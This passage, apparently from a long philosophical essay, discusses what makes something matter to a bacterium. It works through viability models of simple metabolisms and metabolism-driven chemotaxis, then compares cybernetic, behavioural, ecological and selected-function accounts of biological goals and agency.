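The three terms stand for the backward reaction, the forward reaction and decay. The constants k_b, k_f and k_d set their speeds. Barandiaran and Egbert chose k_b = 0.45, k_f = 1 and k_d = 1, in arbitrary units, so the equation becomes:

dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

Suppose F stays at 1.4. If A is 1, the rate of change is −0.375, because so little A cannot replace itself as fast as it decays. If A is 3, the rate is +1.275 and the metabolism grows. If A is 9, the backward reaction is fast enough to bring the rate down to about −7. Between these values, A neither rises nor falls at two levels, about 1.76 and 7.57. The higher level is stable, so a cell that drifts slightly from it returns. The lower level is unstable, so a cell just above it grows towards 7.57 and a cell just below it shrinks towards zero, which is also stable.

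The unstable level is therefore a boundary between living and dying. With less food, the cell needs more A to survive, and the two living levels move closer together until they meet at an F of about 1.09. Below that food level, no cell can survive for long, however much A it starts with, unless the food increases.

Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide all the combinations of A and F into regions.

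| Region | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Viable | The cell survives if the food level stays the same | A = 3, F = 1.4: A rises to 7.57 |
| Precarious | The cell dies if the food level stays the same, but a change could save it | A = 3, F = 1.0: A falls towards zero |
| Terminal | The cell is still alive, but no possible change in the food level can save it | A very low, with little food |
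| Dead | The metabolism has gone | A = 0 |

The precarious region addresses the complaint about all-or-nothing norms. A cell in this region has lost its viability, meaning that it will die if it stays in its present surroundings, but it is still alive and can recover.

To separate the precarious region from the terminal one, Barandiaran and Egbert add to the equation the assumption that F can change only so fast, perhaps because the membrane lets in only so much food at a time. Without that limit, food could jump to any level, and any cell with some A left could recover. A cell with A at 0.5, for example, would need F to rise just above 4.1.

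### Judging a movement

For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert find the smallest steady increase in F that would bring the cell back to viability before it is too late. They call the full set of these increases the normative field. One can picture it as a map of arrows that point towards more food and are longer where the need is more urgent. A cell short of both food and A needs a steeper increase than a cell with little food but plenty of A, which has more time.

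Norm-following behaviour is then behaviour whose effect correlates positively with the normative field. Behaviour that correlates negatively goes against the norm.

Suppose a cell has A at 3 in a place where F is 1.0. The equation gives a rate of change of −0.525, so A is falling. The cell will die if it stays there, because F is too low for any cell to survive. Solving the equation numerically shows that if F rose steadily, it would have to rise by a little over 0.06 per unit of time for the cell to recover.

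Barandiaran and Egbert's simplest swimmer always moves straight towards the peak of the food supply, at a speed of one tenth its distance from the peak. At distance x from the peak, the food level is F = 2e^(−x²). Where F is 1.0, swimming this way raises F by about 0.14 per unit of time, more than twice the minimum. After about 1.1 units of time, F has reached about 1.15, and A stops falling at roughly 2.7 as the cell enters the viable region. If the cell stopped swimming shortly afterwards, where F is 1.2, A would climb to about 5.6 and stay there, so the movement was right for the cell.

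If the cell had swum the other way, F would have dropped and A would have fallen faster, so the movement would have been wrong. A third cell might swim in the right direction but raise F by only 0.05 per unit of time. It would die even though its behaviour followed the norm. Barandiaran and Egbert account for such cases by dividing the precarious region into an adaptive region, from which the cell's behaviour can rescue it, and a futile region, from which it cannot. A cell can be in the futile region because it swims too slowly or because there is too little food within reach.

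Whether a cell needs to move depends on its condition as well as its surroundings. A cell with A at 3 is safe where F is 1.2, but one with A at 2 will die there unless it finds more food.

The normative field is zero within the viable region, so a cell with A at 3 that moves from F = 1.3 to F = 1.4 is doing neither well nor badly by this standard, because it would have survived anyway. Di Paolo wanted to explain why more sugar can be better than enough sugar. This model explains it only for cells in danger, whose degree of need it measures.

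Barandiaran and Egbert also simulated a less perfect swimmer. It runs and tumbles like *E. coli*, and a random error sometimes makes it misjudge whether food is increasing. They plotted three typical cells that started at different distances from the peak. One began in the precarious region and at first moved with the field. It then wandered away from the food, recovered, left the viable region again and finally returned to stay. Barandiaran and Egbert call its two wrong turns mistakes. Another cell drifted slightly away from the food at first. A had fallen to about 2 by the time it turned round, and the cell died while swimming in the right direction.

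The cell's mistake was to move in a direction that made its death more likely. The equation shows this without assigning any content to the cell's internal states, so a mistake here does not require the cell to represent anything.

### A cell that cannot detect its own norm

The normative field describes what would happen to the cell under various conditions. It has no influence on the cell, and nothing inside the cell measures it. Barandiaran and Egbert stress that norms in their model are not mechanisms and do not cause anything.

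The swimmers respond only to F, so they would behave the same way whether A was high or low. They usually do the right thing because more food is never harmful in this model. Barandiaran and Egbert ask whether a system that follows its norms so blindly is an agent at all. They suggest that full agency may require the processes that set the norm to influence behaviour, which would happen if the cell responded to A.

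They also concede in a note that the model arguably fails the other two conditions from *Defining Agency*, individuality and asymmetry. A single reaction is too simple to make an individual, and the surroundings determine everything the swimmer does. The calculation therefore bears only on normativity.

### Letting the metabolism steer

Egbert and colleagues' 2010 model simulates cells whose metabolism controls their swimming. Each cell takes in an energy source and a building material and uses them to make more of the catalyst that drives its metabolism. The more catalyst it contains, the more likely it is to tumble. It has no receptors, signalling pathway or memory of past concentrations.

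A well-fed cell therefore tumbles almost constantly and stays in place. A hungry one runs more and wanders at random until it reaches a place where its metabolism picks up. The researchers call this selective stopping. No single run is aimed at food, so whether a hungry cell's behaviour correlates with the normative field would depend on how long one watched it.

Egbert and colleagues usually placed 100 cells evenly across a square 200 units wide and changed what was in it. They ran six experiments:

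1. With one source of both nutrients, the cells gathered around it.
2. When the researchers added a second kind of food everywhere, the cells largely stopped gathering at the first source, because they were already well fed.
3. With two different foods in two corners, the cells gathered in both. The researchers then added a chemical that made one food unusable. The cells left that corner and continued to gather in the other.
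4. Cells in uniform food moved away from a substance that disrupted their metabolism, although they had no means of detecting it except its effect on them.
5. One food was useless to cells that lacked a certain ingredient, which was available only in a strip on the far side of the square. Only the cells that had visited the strip gathered at the food.
6. The two nutrients increased in different directions, and there was a patch of poison. In 50 trials, the cells ended up where the combination could sustain their metabolism. These places did not have the most of either nutrient.

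The fifth experiment is the most useful for the question of mattering because the same food attracted only the cells that could use it. *Behavioral metabolution*, a later paper by Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo on the same kind of model, describes the link between metabolism and behaviour as a way of evaluating a new situation on the spot. It gives the example of a cell meeting a compound that activates a new metabolic pathway. Such a cell could respond well to a food that none of its ancestors had met.

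Real *E. coli* gathers around MeAsp, an attractant that does nothing for its metabolism. A cell of this kind would not gather there, because such a substance would not make it stop.

The experiments show that a metabolism could steer a cell without receptors, but not that any bacterium steers this way. The first four reproduce effects that biologists had reported in bacteria, but the researchers chose the chemical constants by hand, partly so that the model would show the effects that interested them. They present the model as a proof of concept.

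### Steering by the surroundings, the metabolism or both

Detecting food directly also has an advantage, because a trace of sugar may be too small to affect a cell's metabolism but still be a good sign of where to find more. Egbert therefore compared the two kinds of steering in a 2013 paper, also called *Bacterial chemotaxis*.

He used the same metabolic equation as before, but made the cell burst if A reaches 8. Without this limit, the best policy would always be to find as much food as possible. With it, more food is sometimes worse, because a cell that stays where F is above 1.45 will either starve or grow until it bursts, unless A sits exactly at the unstable level.

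Egbert gave the cells four rules for changing the food level around them, by swimming or in some other way. He capped the rate of change at 2 per unit of time and tuned each rule to help the cell survive as well as possible.

| What the cell responds to | Rule after tuning | Main weakness or strength |
|---|---|---|
| The food level | dF/dt = 9.4(1.12 − F) | It ignores the state of the metabolism and may reduce food when the cell needs more |
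| The amount of A | dF/dt = 10(4 − A) | It ignores the food level and may react too late to prevent bursting |
| The rate at which A changes | dF/dt = −10(dA/dt) | It rescues many cells but can leave them close to death |
| Both, with a smooth switch at A ≈ 2.65 | Mostly the change in A when A is low, and mostly the food level when A is high | It saves the most cells and keeps them well inside the viable region |

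Egbert started cells from 65,536 combinations of A and F and counted the survivors. The cells that used both kinds of information survived from the most starting points, followed by those that responded to the rate of change in A, those that responded to food, and those that responded to the amount of A. He warns that different constants might reverse the order of the last two. He expects a simple response to food or metabolism alone to fall short whenever a cell can have too little or too much and its growth does not rise in proportion to its food.

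Suppose a cell responds only to food, and that A is 2 and F is 1.4. The cell would survive if it did nothing, because A is above the unstable level of 1.76. But its rule makes it bring F down to 1.12, and at that food level it needs A to be almost 3 to survive. The cell dies even though the rule works as designed. No food level is right for every cell, so a cell that detects only food will sometimes do the wrong thing even if it reads the food level perfectly.

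Responding to the rate of change works better because that rate depends on both A and F, so the cell gets indirect information about both. But this strategy doesn't distinguish between steady states, so some cells settle at the unstable level, where a small disturbance could kill them.

Egbert then put simulated bacteria in a fixed gradient to see whether an outside observer could tell the rules apart. Under all four rules, many cells ended up in the same place, part of the way up the gradient, where F was about 1.25, but they moved differently on the way there. Those that responded only to food moved in the same way whether they had started hungry or full. Those that responded to the amount of A overshot and swung back repeatedly. Under the other two rules, cells that started low on A went further up the gradient than the rest, and under the combined rule they came back down once they had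 recovered. Egbert suggests that biologists could look for such differences by starving or overfeeding real bacteria before putting them in a gradient.

### Why survival counts as success

These models show that one can define a norm for a system without mentioning a designer or an evolutionary history. The cell with A at 3 and F at 1.0 has no equivalent of the thermostat's dial. That it should move towards food follows from its reaction rates and present state, and would still follow if the cell had formed by chance a moment ago.

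Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction rates so that the cell would have both a stable living state and a stable dead one, whereas in a real cell chemistry sets the rates. Whether a simulated cell has norms or only depicts them is a separate question. Egbert's later model also has a bursting point put in by hand, which is the kind of limit he and Barandiaran had criticised. He defends it by arguing that even the detailed models of metabolism then available lacked such limits, so he would have had to add arbitrary ones to those as well.

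The larger assumption is that continuing to exist is the standard. With F at 1.4, the equation has two stable outcomes, A = 7.57 and A = 0, and the mathematics doesn't mark either as success or failure. One could equally calculate the smallest reduction in food that would kill a healthy cell. For a cell with A at 3, keeping F below about 1.1 would be enough. The arrows on a map of these reductions would point towards death, and they would be as objective as the arrows in the normative field.

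Barandiaran and Egbert prefer survival because, following Kant and Jonas, they argue that a thing's norms come from what makes its existence possible. At A = 0 there is no cell left, so the cell cannot be in that state, let alone succeed in reaching it. This breaks the symmetry between the two outcomes, but it relies on a philosophical premise about where norms come from that does not follow from the equation.

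More recent work makes the same assumption. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that once a self-maintaining system is precarious, its continued existence "becomes normatively structured", because some courses of events preserve it and others destroy it. But events can also preserve or destroy much simpler things. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) sketches a viability region for a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the computer program Game of Life. Some surroundings let the glider continue and others destroy it, and the program's rules determine the boundary between them. Few people would conclude that anything matters to a glider. The cell and the glider both have a computable limit to their survival, so someone who thinks that food matters to the cell needs to say what the cell has that the glider lacks.

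## The view that goals are patterns in behaviour

On the view that goals are patterns in behaviour, a bacterium and a homing torpedo can have goals in the same sense. People who hold this view need not say what a cell has that a glider lacks. An observer identifies a system's goal by watching the system, disturbing it and seeing what it does next.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces one of the founding papers of cybernetics, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), to that work. In the paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to study any object by relating its output to its input, while ignoring its internal structure. They called an object's behaviour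 purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in space or time, to something else.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought that voluntary action shows why the idea of purpose is needed. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses that result, not a sequence of muscle contractions. They also denied that every machine is purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands do not move toward a final position, and someone can fire a gun at random. By contrast, they called machines such as target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful".

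The torpedo has negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct its course when it strays. Rosenblueth and his colleagues defined teleological behaviour, or behaviour that can be explained by its purpose, as behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the final state. This definition removed an old objection to purposes in science, that they require a cause that comes after its effect, because the torpedo's correction is caused by its present error.

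The definition also allows for failure. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal from the other side, turn back too far and swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. When these patients lift a glass of water, their hands swing so much that the water spills.

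Their single-celled example was an amoeba, which follows a source without predicting where it will go, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. *E. coli* is harder to classify. Signals from the sugar modify its swimming, which would satisfy a loose version of the definition. But nothing in the cell measures its distance from the place with the most sugar, and its feedback corrects only the activity of CheA. If behaviour is purposeful only when the remaining distance from the goal controls it, chemotaxis may not be purposeful.

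### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers now more often use two criteria, persistence and plasticity, that do not involve error signals. Babcock and McShea take them from Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that trajectory from different starting points. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from a dung pile shows both, because it resumes its course after going around a stone and can set off from any point around the pile.

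The philosopher Fermín Fulda uses the same words slightly differently in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, a 2025 preprint. For him, a persistent system holds its trajectory despite disturbances, and a plastic one changes its trajectory to allow for them. His example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if it had run straight on, so would the cheetah. The whole set of things the cheetah would have done shows that it has a goal, but most of them never happen, and an observer of a single chase sees only one.

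The criteria are easy to meet. A rock dropped into a well reaches the bottom from any point above the shaft, and if it hits the wall, it goes on falling. Babcock and McShea accept that the rock is goal-directed, though only minimally. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, use persistence and plasticity too, as the minimum for having any intelligence, but they say that a thermostat has both and a piece of granite has neither. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as the system, because a rock does nothing on its own but falls reliably in the Earth's gravity.

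### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea think the rock is useful because it shows where direction comes from. In their field theory, a goal-directed system consists of a small entity and a larger structure, called a field, that surrounds and guides it. The rock's field is gravity, and the beetle's is the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

They support this with an engineering argument. If a beetle followed a complete list of the leg movements needed to walk away from the pile, one knock would put it off course, and the rest of the list would take it in the wrong direction. A beetle that steers by the sky can correct itself, because the sky is still overhead after the knock. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

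For *E. coli*, the field is the sugar gradient. The organisational account treats the gradient as a trigger for the cell's mechanisms, but Babcock and McShea treat it as the source of guidance. Brown and Berg's experiment supports them on this point, because the cells made longer runs but, without a gradient, did not drift in any particular direction.

A gradient has an up and a down, but the cell's own chemistry determines which way it swims. *E. coli* swims up a gradient of sugar and down a gradient of a repellent. Babcock and McShea allow for this when they say that one must know an entity's internal mechanisms to tell whether it will be goal-directed in a given field. Their theory therefore explains how a cell can keep to a direction better than it explains why that direction is the cell's goal.

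Babcock and McShea also separate having a goal from being an agent. A swimmer caught in a strong current moves steadily away from the shore, as does a swimmer who wants to escape some noisy children. Both are goal-directed, but only the second acts as an agent, because the states that direct her movement, such as wanting quiet, are inside her. They define agency as control of a system by structures within it, where A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. Agency comes in degrees, and systems with more levels of internal control generally have more of it. A rock has almost none, while a bacterium has some because it controls its flagella.

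On this view, a bacterium in a sugar gradient has less agency than one swimming aimlessly in plain water, because the gradient partly controls it. Babcock and McShea accept this odd result, and add that the bacterium with more agency eventually starves. They also attribute some agency to hurricanes, in which the rotation of the whole storm directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. They regard it as a virtue of the theory that agency need not be good for the agent.

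### What the surroundings afford

The philosopher Denis Walsh, in a remark quoted by the John Templeton Foundation (2023), calls organisms "fundamentally purposive entities". He and Fulda have developed an ecological account on which an organism's goals show in how it uses its options in a particular setting. The account has three central terms, which Fulda defines through one another:

- A **goal** is a state that a system tends to reach and maintain, persistently and plastically, by favouring some of its possible responses over others.
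- A **repertoire** is the range of responses that the system can draw on.
- An **affordance** is something in the relation between the organism and its surroundings that helps or hinders the use of the repertoire in pursuit of the goal.

A bacterium in a glucose gradient can run or tumble, and glucose nourishes it. The cell runs for longer when the concentration rises because, in these circumstances, it must do so to reach the glucose. A chemist could explain the same run by tracing the signal from receptor to motor. Fulda doesn't dispute that explanation, but he thinks it leaves out what the cell would have done if its goal or surroundings had been different.

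More formally, a system S does *m* to reach G in circumstances C if *m* is necessary, or at least good enough, for reaching G in C, and if S would have done something else had G required it. One can test this by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same and checking whether the response changes to fit the new circumstances. The goal also sets a norm for behaviour. If the cell's goal is to reach glucose, tumbling just as the concentration begins to rise is a mistake, in the sense that it is the wrong means to that goal.

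Glucose is an affordance only for organisms that can use it, which is close to Thompson's point about sucrose. But Fulda, unlike Thompson, concludes that the bacterium's goals lie in the pattern of how it interacts with its surroundings. He says the goals are intrinsic to the bacterium for that reason, not because they are physically inside it.

How well *E. coli* fits this account depends on how much its behaviour would change if one pathway failed. Fulda says the cell would have used another response from its repertoire. There is some support for this in the case of glucose, because the machinery that imports the sugar provides a second route to the motors. But Adler's mutants had no other response, although they could still use the food. A cheetah has far more options, and so does *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that Fulda also mentions, which switches between several ways of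 avoiding an irritant. If goals depend on repertoires, *E. coli* has a goal in a fairly weak sense.

### Automata or thinkers

The main attraction of the ecological account is that it avoids a choice that Fulda thinks has distorted the discussion of bacteria (*Natural Agency*, 2017). He traces this choice to what he calls the Cartesian conception, after René Descartes, who regarded animals as machines. On this conception, agency requires cognition, so a goal-directed system must represent its goals, as desires do, and the means to them, as beliefs do (Fulda, *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, conference abstract, 2013).

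Bacteria respond appropriately to a wide range of conditions. If only thinkers can be agents, one must either treat bacteria as unthinking automata or accept them as agents and credit them with full cognition. Fulda rejects both sides of this dilemma. He argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that he expects of a thinker. A person who learns that the sugar in her tea is salt, for example, can stop drinking, warn others or blame whoever filled the bowl, and what she should do depends on everything else she believes.

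He avoids the problem by dropping the assumption that agency requires cognition. If agency is a capacity to respond to affordances, bacteria can be agents without having beliefs or desires. They are near one end of a continuum, and people are towards the other. Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, takes the same approach and treats cognition as a special form of agency.

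This argument works against someone who infers that bacteria think because they pursue goals, but less well against someone who is content to call them automata. Calling them automata seems unacceptable only if automata cannot be adaptive, and the torpedo of 1943 was already adaptive. *Biological agency*, a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, takes this view. It argues that feedback mechanisms produced by natural selection explain the phenomena better, and that no evidence suggests talk of agency would help experimenters. To answer this critique, Fulda needs to show that descriptions in terms of goals explain something that feedback does not.

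### When it pays to ascribe a goal

One way to show this is to ask whether anyone could predict the system's behaviour without mentioning goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made that question central in the 1970s with what he called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance supposes that a system has beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would be rational given them. For example, a chess player facing a computer cannot follow the currents in its circuits, so she assumes that it wants to win. When she sees that its queen is in danger, she expects the queen to move.

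Dennett held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. He thought the patterns in behaviour are real and that an observer who refused to use the stance would miss them, so people can't ascribe beliefs and desires as they please. On his view, a goal that people ascribe with enough success is one the system has, so the difference between ascribed goals and a system's own goals largely disappears. Some formal measures of goal-directedness in AI systems build on this idea.

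Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how bodies grow and regenerate, has built a research programme on a variant of this view. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* sets out the programme and holds that experiments, not philosophy, must decide how much agency a system has. It would be a mistake to say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because basic thermodynamics is enough to predict what the flask does. But a physicist who knows only Newton's laws cannot predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go. Levin and Resnik therefore say that a goal exists wherever tools such as control theory and behavioural science allow good prediction and control. They regard a household thermostat as an agent, and they say that detecting agency is fallible and depends on the observer.

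They argue that this approach is useful in the laboratory. In one of their examples, a leg regrew over a year and a half after a 24-hour stimulus. The researchers didn't have to direct each cell, because the tissue controlled most of the regrowth. A large response to a small trigger is not enough to show that a system has a goal, since pressing the button on a washing machine also starts a long and complicated process. The ability to correct errors is better evidence. A washing machine would fail if its drum were in the wrong place, but Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, describes tadpoles that recovered after experimenters moved their facial organs to the wrong places. The eyes and jaws travelled along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face.

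Levin also proposes comparing systems by the scale of the goals they can pursue. He draws a boundary around the most distant events, in space and time, that a system can measure and try to affect, and calls this its cognitive light cone. The name is an analogy with a diagram in relativity theory. A tick's cone is small. A dog remembers a good deal, but cannot concern itself with what will happen in the next town or in two weeks. People may work towards things that will happen after their deaths.

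By this measure, *E. coli* would have a very small cone. Going by Berg's figures, it compares concentrations over about four seconds and swims about 80 micrometres in that time. Levin thinks that even this short memory allows a kind of anticipation, because a recent rise in concentration helps predict what lies ahead.

The measure also defines what counts as a single self. Levin holds that the parts of a self are whatever works together towards a goal, so a self's boundary can change. Cells in a healthy body exchange signals and together maintain organs far larger than any of them. When a cell loses contact with its neighbours, it may go back to pursuing only its own growth. Levin describes cancer in this way, and he thinks the cell is no more selfish than before but serves a smaller self.

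He says that the boundary indicates "what things this system can possibly care about", but he defines goals in the engineering sense, as states that a feedback system works to bring about. In this sense of "care", a thermostat cares about the temperature of a room. Apart from some brief closing remarks, he makes no claims about consciousness. The measure gives the size of a system's concerns once one has decided that it has any.

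Some critics say that software only behaves as if it had motives and does not actually care about anything. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* replies that nobody agrees on which living things care either, such as whether fish, single cells or mitochondria do. (Mitochondria are the energy-producing structures inside cells, and were once independent organisms.) Engineers can also combine living cells with robotic parts in any proportion, so there is no percentage of living tissue at which real caring begins. This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it does not show that there is no difference, because the two ends of a gradual change can still differ, as noon and midnight do. Barandiaran also allows for a gradual transition.

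### Fulda against the organisational account

In his 2025 preprint, Fulda compares the ecological account with the organisational one and sets two tests for any theory that treats agency as part of nature. The theory should explain where agency fits among physical causes, and show that goals explain something that nothing else does. He thinks the organisational account passes only the first test. It identifies a physical arrangement, closure of constraints, and treats behaviour that helps maintain this arrangement as agency.

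He has two objections to its treatment of goals. One is that it confuses different kinds of dependence. A cell's survival depends causally on getting food, but we cannot tell from this what the cell would have done if the food had been somewhere else. A system with several ways of reaching its goal does not need the one it used, so behaviour can plainly have a purpose without being necessary for survival.

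Fulda also objects that many goals have little to do with survival. An animal can fail to catch an insect, or to lower its body temperature slightly, and still live. If goals are conditions of continued existence, he argues, an animal cannot do badly and survive. Di Paolo introduced adaptivity to deal with a similar problem, and Barandiaran and Egbert's calculation distinguishes mild need from urgent need, so the charge that survival is all or nothing no longer applies to those versions. The missed insect is still a difficulty, because a well-fed frog that misses one fly has failed at something even though its survival is unaffected.

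Fulda, who supports the ecological account, also acknowledges its weakness. It treats the inside of an organism as a black box, so it describes what agents do but leaves open what kind of physical system can do it.

Fulda traces the disagreement to different ideas about what defines a natural property. Gold is defined by its atomic structure, so a metal that only looks and behaves like gold is not gold. Viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, is defined by behaviour. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but all have some viscosity because of how they behave when something pushes them. Their molecules explain how each fluid comes to be viscous. Fulda thinks agency is like viscosity. He proposes that biologists first identify agents by their behaviour and then use the organisational account to explain how some physical systems can behave that way.

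Defenders of the organisational account would lose their definition under this arrangement, and passages that Fulda quotes show why they would object. Barandiaran and his colleagues hold that a proper definition must say what sort of system can generate the features of agency by itself, which requires looking inside the system. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson argues that behaviour is good evidence of purposiveness, but that purposiveness depends on the internal organisation that produces the behaviour. Fulda also suggests that defenders could reply that an explanation can be causal without being mechanical, and that it may be too much to demand that goals provide a wholly different kind of explanation.

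The comparison with viscosity holds only if behaviour can't mislead us about goals. A liquid that flows exactly like honey under every test has the viscosity of honey. Suppose an experimenter monitors the sugar concentration in water and uses a laser to drag a plastic bead towards the peak. The bead can start anywhere, and it returns to its course when something knocks it aside. Most people would say that the goal is the experimenter's. A defender of the behavioural view can answer that the relevant system is the bead together with the experimenter, and that switching off the laser would show that the bead doesn't steer itself. That seems right, but it requires asking what produces the bead's movement, which is much closer to looking inside the system than measuring viscosity is.

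### Success without benefit

These views fall well short of explaining how something can matter to a system. The torpedo has a definite goal and can succeed or fail, but it destroys itself when it succeeds, and nothing in the pattern of its behaviour makes this good or bad for it. Conversely, the kitten warmed by its mother benefits from the warmth without doing anything to get it.

Fulda comes closest to connecting the two, because he treats the bacterium's metabolic need for nourishment as its goal. But the cell swims towards useless MeAsp just as it swims towards food. If we judge its goal by what it would have done in other circumstances, the swimming is directed at the attractant, whether or not the attractant nourishes it. Fulda could reply that we should look at everything the cell does over its lifetime, including growing and dividing. He would then need to explain why this wider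 pattern reveals the cell's real goal and the swimming does not. The obvious reason is that the wider pattern keeps the cell and its descendants alive.

A more radical reply would be that mattering is also a pattern in behaviour. Levin and Resnik point out that a gazelle fleeing a cheetah puts survival before feeding. One could say that a thing matters to a system in proportion to what the system gives up for it, which an observer could measure. But a robot vacuum cleaner stops cleaning to recharge, and this ranking of goals is as observable as the gazelle's. Fulda would say that the robot's ranking is not its own, since he holds that the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derive from their designers. That verdict depends on where the goals came from, not on how the machine behaves. If origins count for the machine, they may also count for the bacterium, whose receptors have a long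 history.

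## The view that natural selection supplies the purposes

Selectionists hold that a receptor gets its purpose from its history. Cells whose receptors led them to sugar left more descendants than cells whose receptors did not, and the descendants inherited the receptors. Leading the cell to sugar is therefore the receptor's selected function.

### What a receptor is for

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough definition of what she calls a proper function. An item has a certain effect as its proper function if one of these conditions holds:

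- It is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy. Those items produced the effect, partly because of features that it has inherited from them, and it exists because they did so.
- It is the product of a device that has the effect as its own function, and that normally achieves the effect by making things of this kind.

The condition about copying covers Trg, the receptor that responds to galactose. A cell makes Trg from an inherited gene. In the cell's ancestors, earlier copies of Trg lengthened runs towards galactose, so those cells got more food and left more descendants with the same gene. This is a plausible account of why *E. coli* has the receptor, though nobody observed it happening.

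The condition about devices covers new cases. A cell may meet a mixture of chemicals that none of its ancestors met, and CheR and CheB may then arrange its methyl tags in a pattern that has never existed before. The pattern still has a function, because the two enzymes do their job by making such patterns.

Suppose a mutation leaves a cell with a Trg receptor that cannot bind galactose. The receptor still has the function of detecting galactose, because it is a copy of receptors that did so, and so it is defective. Millikan thinks that accounts based on a thing's current abilities cannot explain such defects. The philosopher Robert Cummins, for instance, defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. By that definition, a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping, while clouds arguably have the function of making rain. Millikan accepts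 that clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but denies that they have a purpose.

The function also doesn't depend on how often the item succeeds. A mating display may usually fail to attract a mate and still be for attracting mates. Millikan objects to defining purposive behaviour as behaviour that tends towards a goal, because any threshold for how strong the tendency must be is arbitrary. Separating function from success rate helps with *E. coli*, whose internal signal in a shallow gradient is barely better than chance. It also helps with the well-fed frog that misses a fly, because the frog's tongue has failed to do what frogs' tongues were selected for doing.

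Millikan's best argument concerns normal conditions. A mouse, Amos, is disposed to run away from cats, but not when he is under water or has just swallowed cyanide, so a theory based on dispositions has to say which conditions count. These can't be average conditions, because if someone threw every other mouse into outer space, the average mouse would be in space, where Amos would be disposed mainly to explode. Nor can they be the best conditions for Amos, since those would include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that the relevant conditions are roughly those in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them survive.

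Barandiaran and his colleagues need some notion of what a cell's receptor is for to explain why the cell is making a mistake when it climbs a gradient of MeAsp, a chemical it cannot use. Selectionists can supply one. If the receptor spread because it led cells to aspartate and other substances they could use, then its purpose is to lead cells to such substances. In the MeAsp gradient, it works mechanically but does not achieve that purpose.

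The view has some difficulty saying which things have a function and when they lose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised February 2026) reports an objection by Paul Davies. If its function is what makes something a Trg receptor, a protein that cannot do the job is not a Trg receptor, so it cannot be a defective one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that a protein's structure also helps determine what kind of thing it is. Functions can change, too. Feathers may have spread first as sexual display, then as insulation and later for flight, so Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection determines a function. On his proposal, bacteria that had lived long enough in a stirred flask, where swimming brings no extra food, might have receptors that no longer have a function.

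### Purposes that need not concern the individual

A selected function sets a norm without requiring the cell to maintain itself, represent anything or feel anything. The function isn't merely an ascribed goal, because the history of selection is a fact whether or not anyone knows it. But it isn't clearly the cell's own goal, because the norm depends on what other cells did in the past. Millikan could reply that ancestry is part of what an organism is, since an animal has to be born of mice to be a mouse.

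Even if she is right, having a purpose of this kind is not enough to make anything matter to the thing that has it. Nothing matters to a screwdriver, but her definition is meant to cover screwdrivers, words and customs as well as organs.

Some inherited purposes conflict with the survival of the individual. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne discuss an example in *Biological agency*. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. If this behaviour spread because frantic males left more offspring, it has a selected function even though it kills them. Cells that die for the benefit of their relatives raise a similar problem.

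The problem also arises inside the cell, with retrotransposons. These are stretches of DNA whose copies end up elsewhere in the genome, and some of them encode an enzyme that cuts the host's DNA to make room for the copy. By Millikan's definition, cutting that DNA is the enzyme's purpose, because earlier copies of the retrotransposon spread by means of it. The cut does not benefit the host, and in the wrong place it can disable a gene that the host needs. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, treat retrotransposons that carry their own copying machinery as candidates for having goals, because they can persist and multiply almost anywhere in the genome. An ordinary human gene does not meet this criterion, because it is copied only as part of a larger stretch of DNA. A cell may therefore contain parts with opposed purposes, and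 selection alone does not determine which of those purposes belong to the cell.

DiFrisco and Gawne do not see the marsupials as a problem. They think human intuitions about benefit and harm are a poor guide to whether a behaviour is adaptive, and that we find out by comparing numbers of offspring. That is a good answer to a question about adaptation, but it does not settle whether anything is bad for the dying male.

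Selectionists have a further reply for animals with desires. Selection may have given an animal desires because they helped its ancestors reproduce, and what the animal desires may then matter to it even when it doesn't help the animal reproduce. Millikan holds that conscious intentions have functions that match their contents, and some philosophers derive the content of all representations from selection. This reply applies to *E. coli* only if the bacterium has something like a desire. If it doesn't, its receptor is still for finding sugar, but it is unclear whether the sugar matters to the cell.

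### The double without a history

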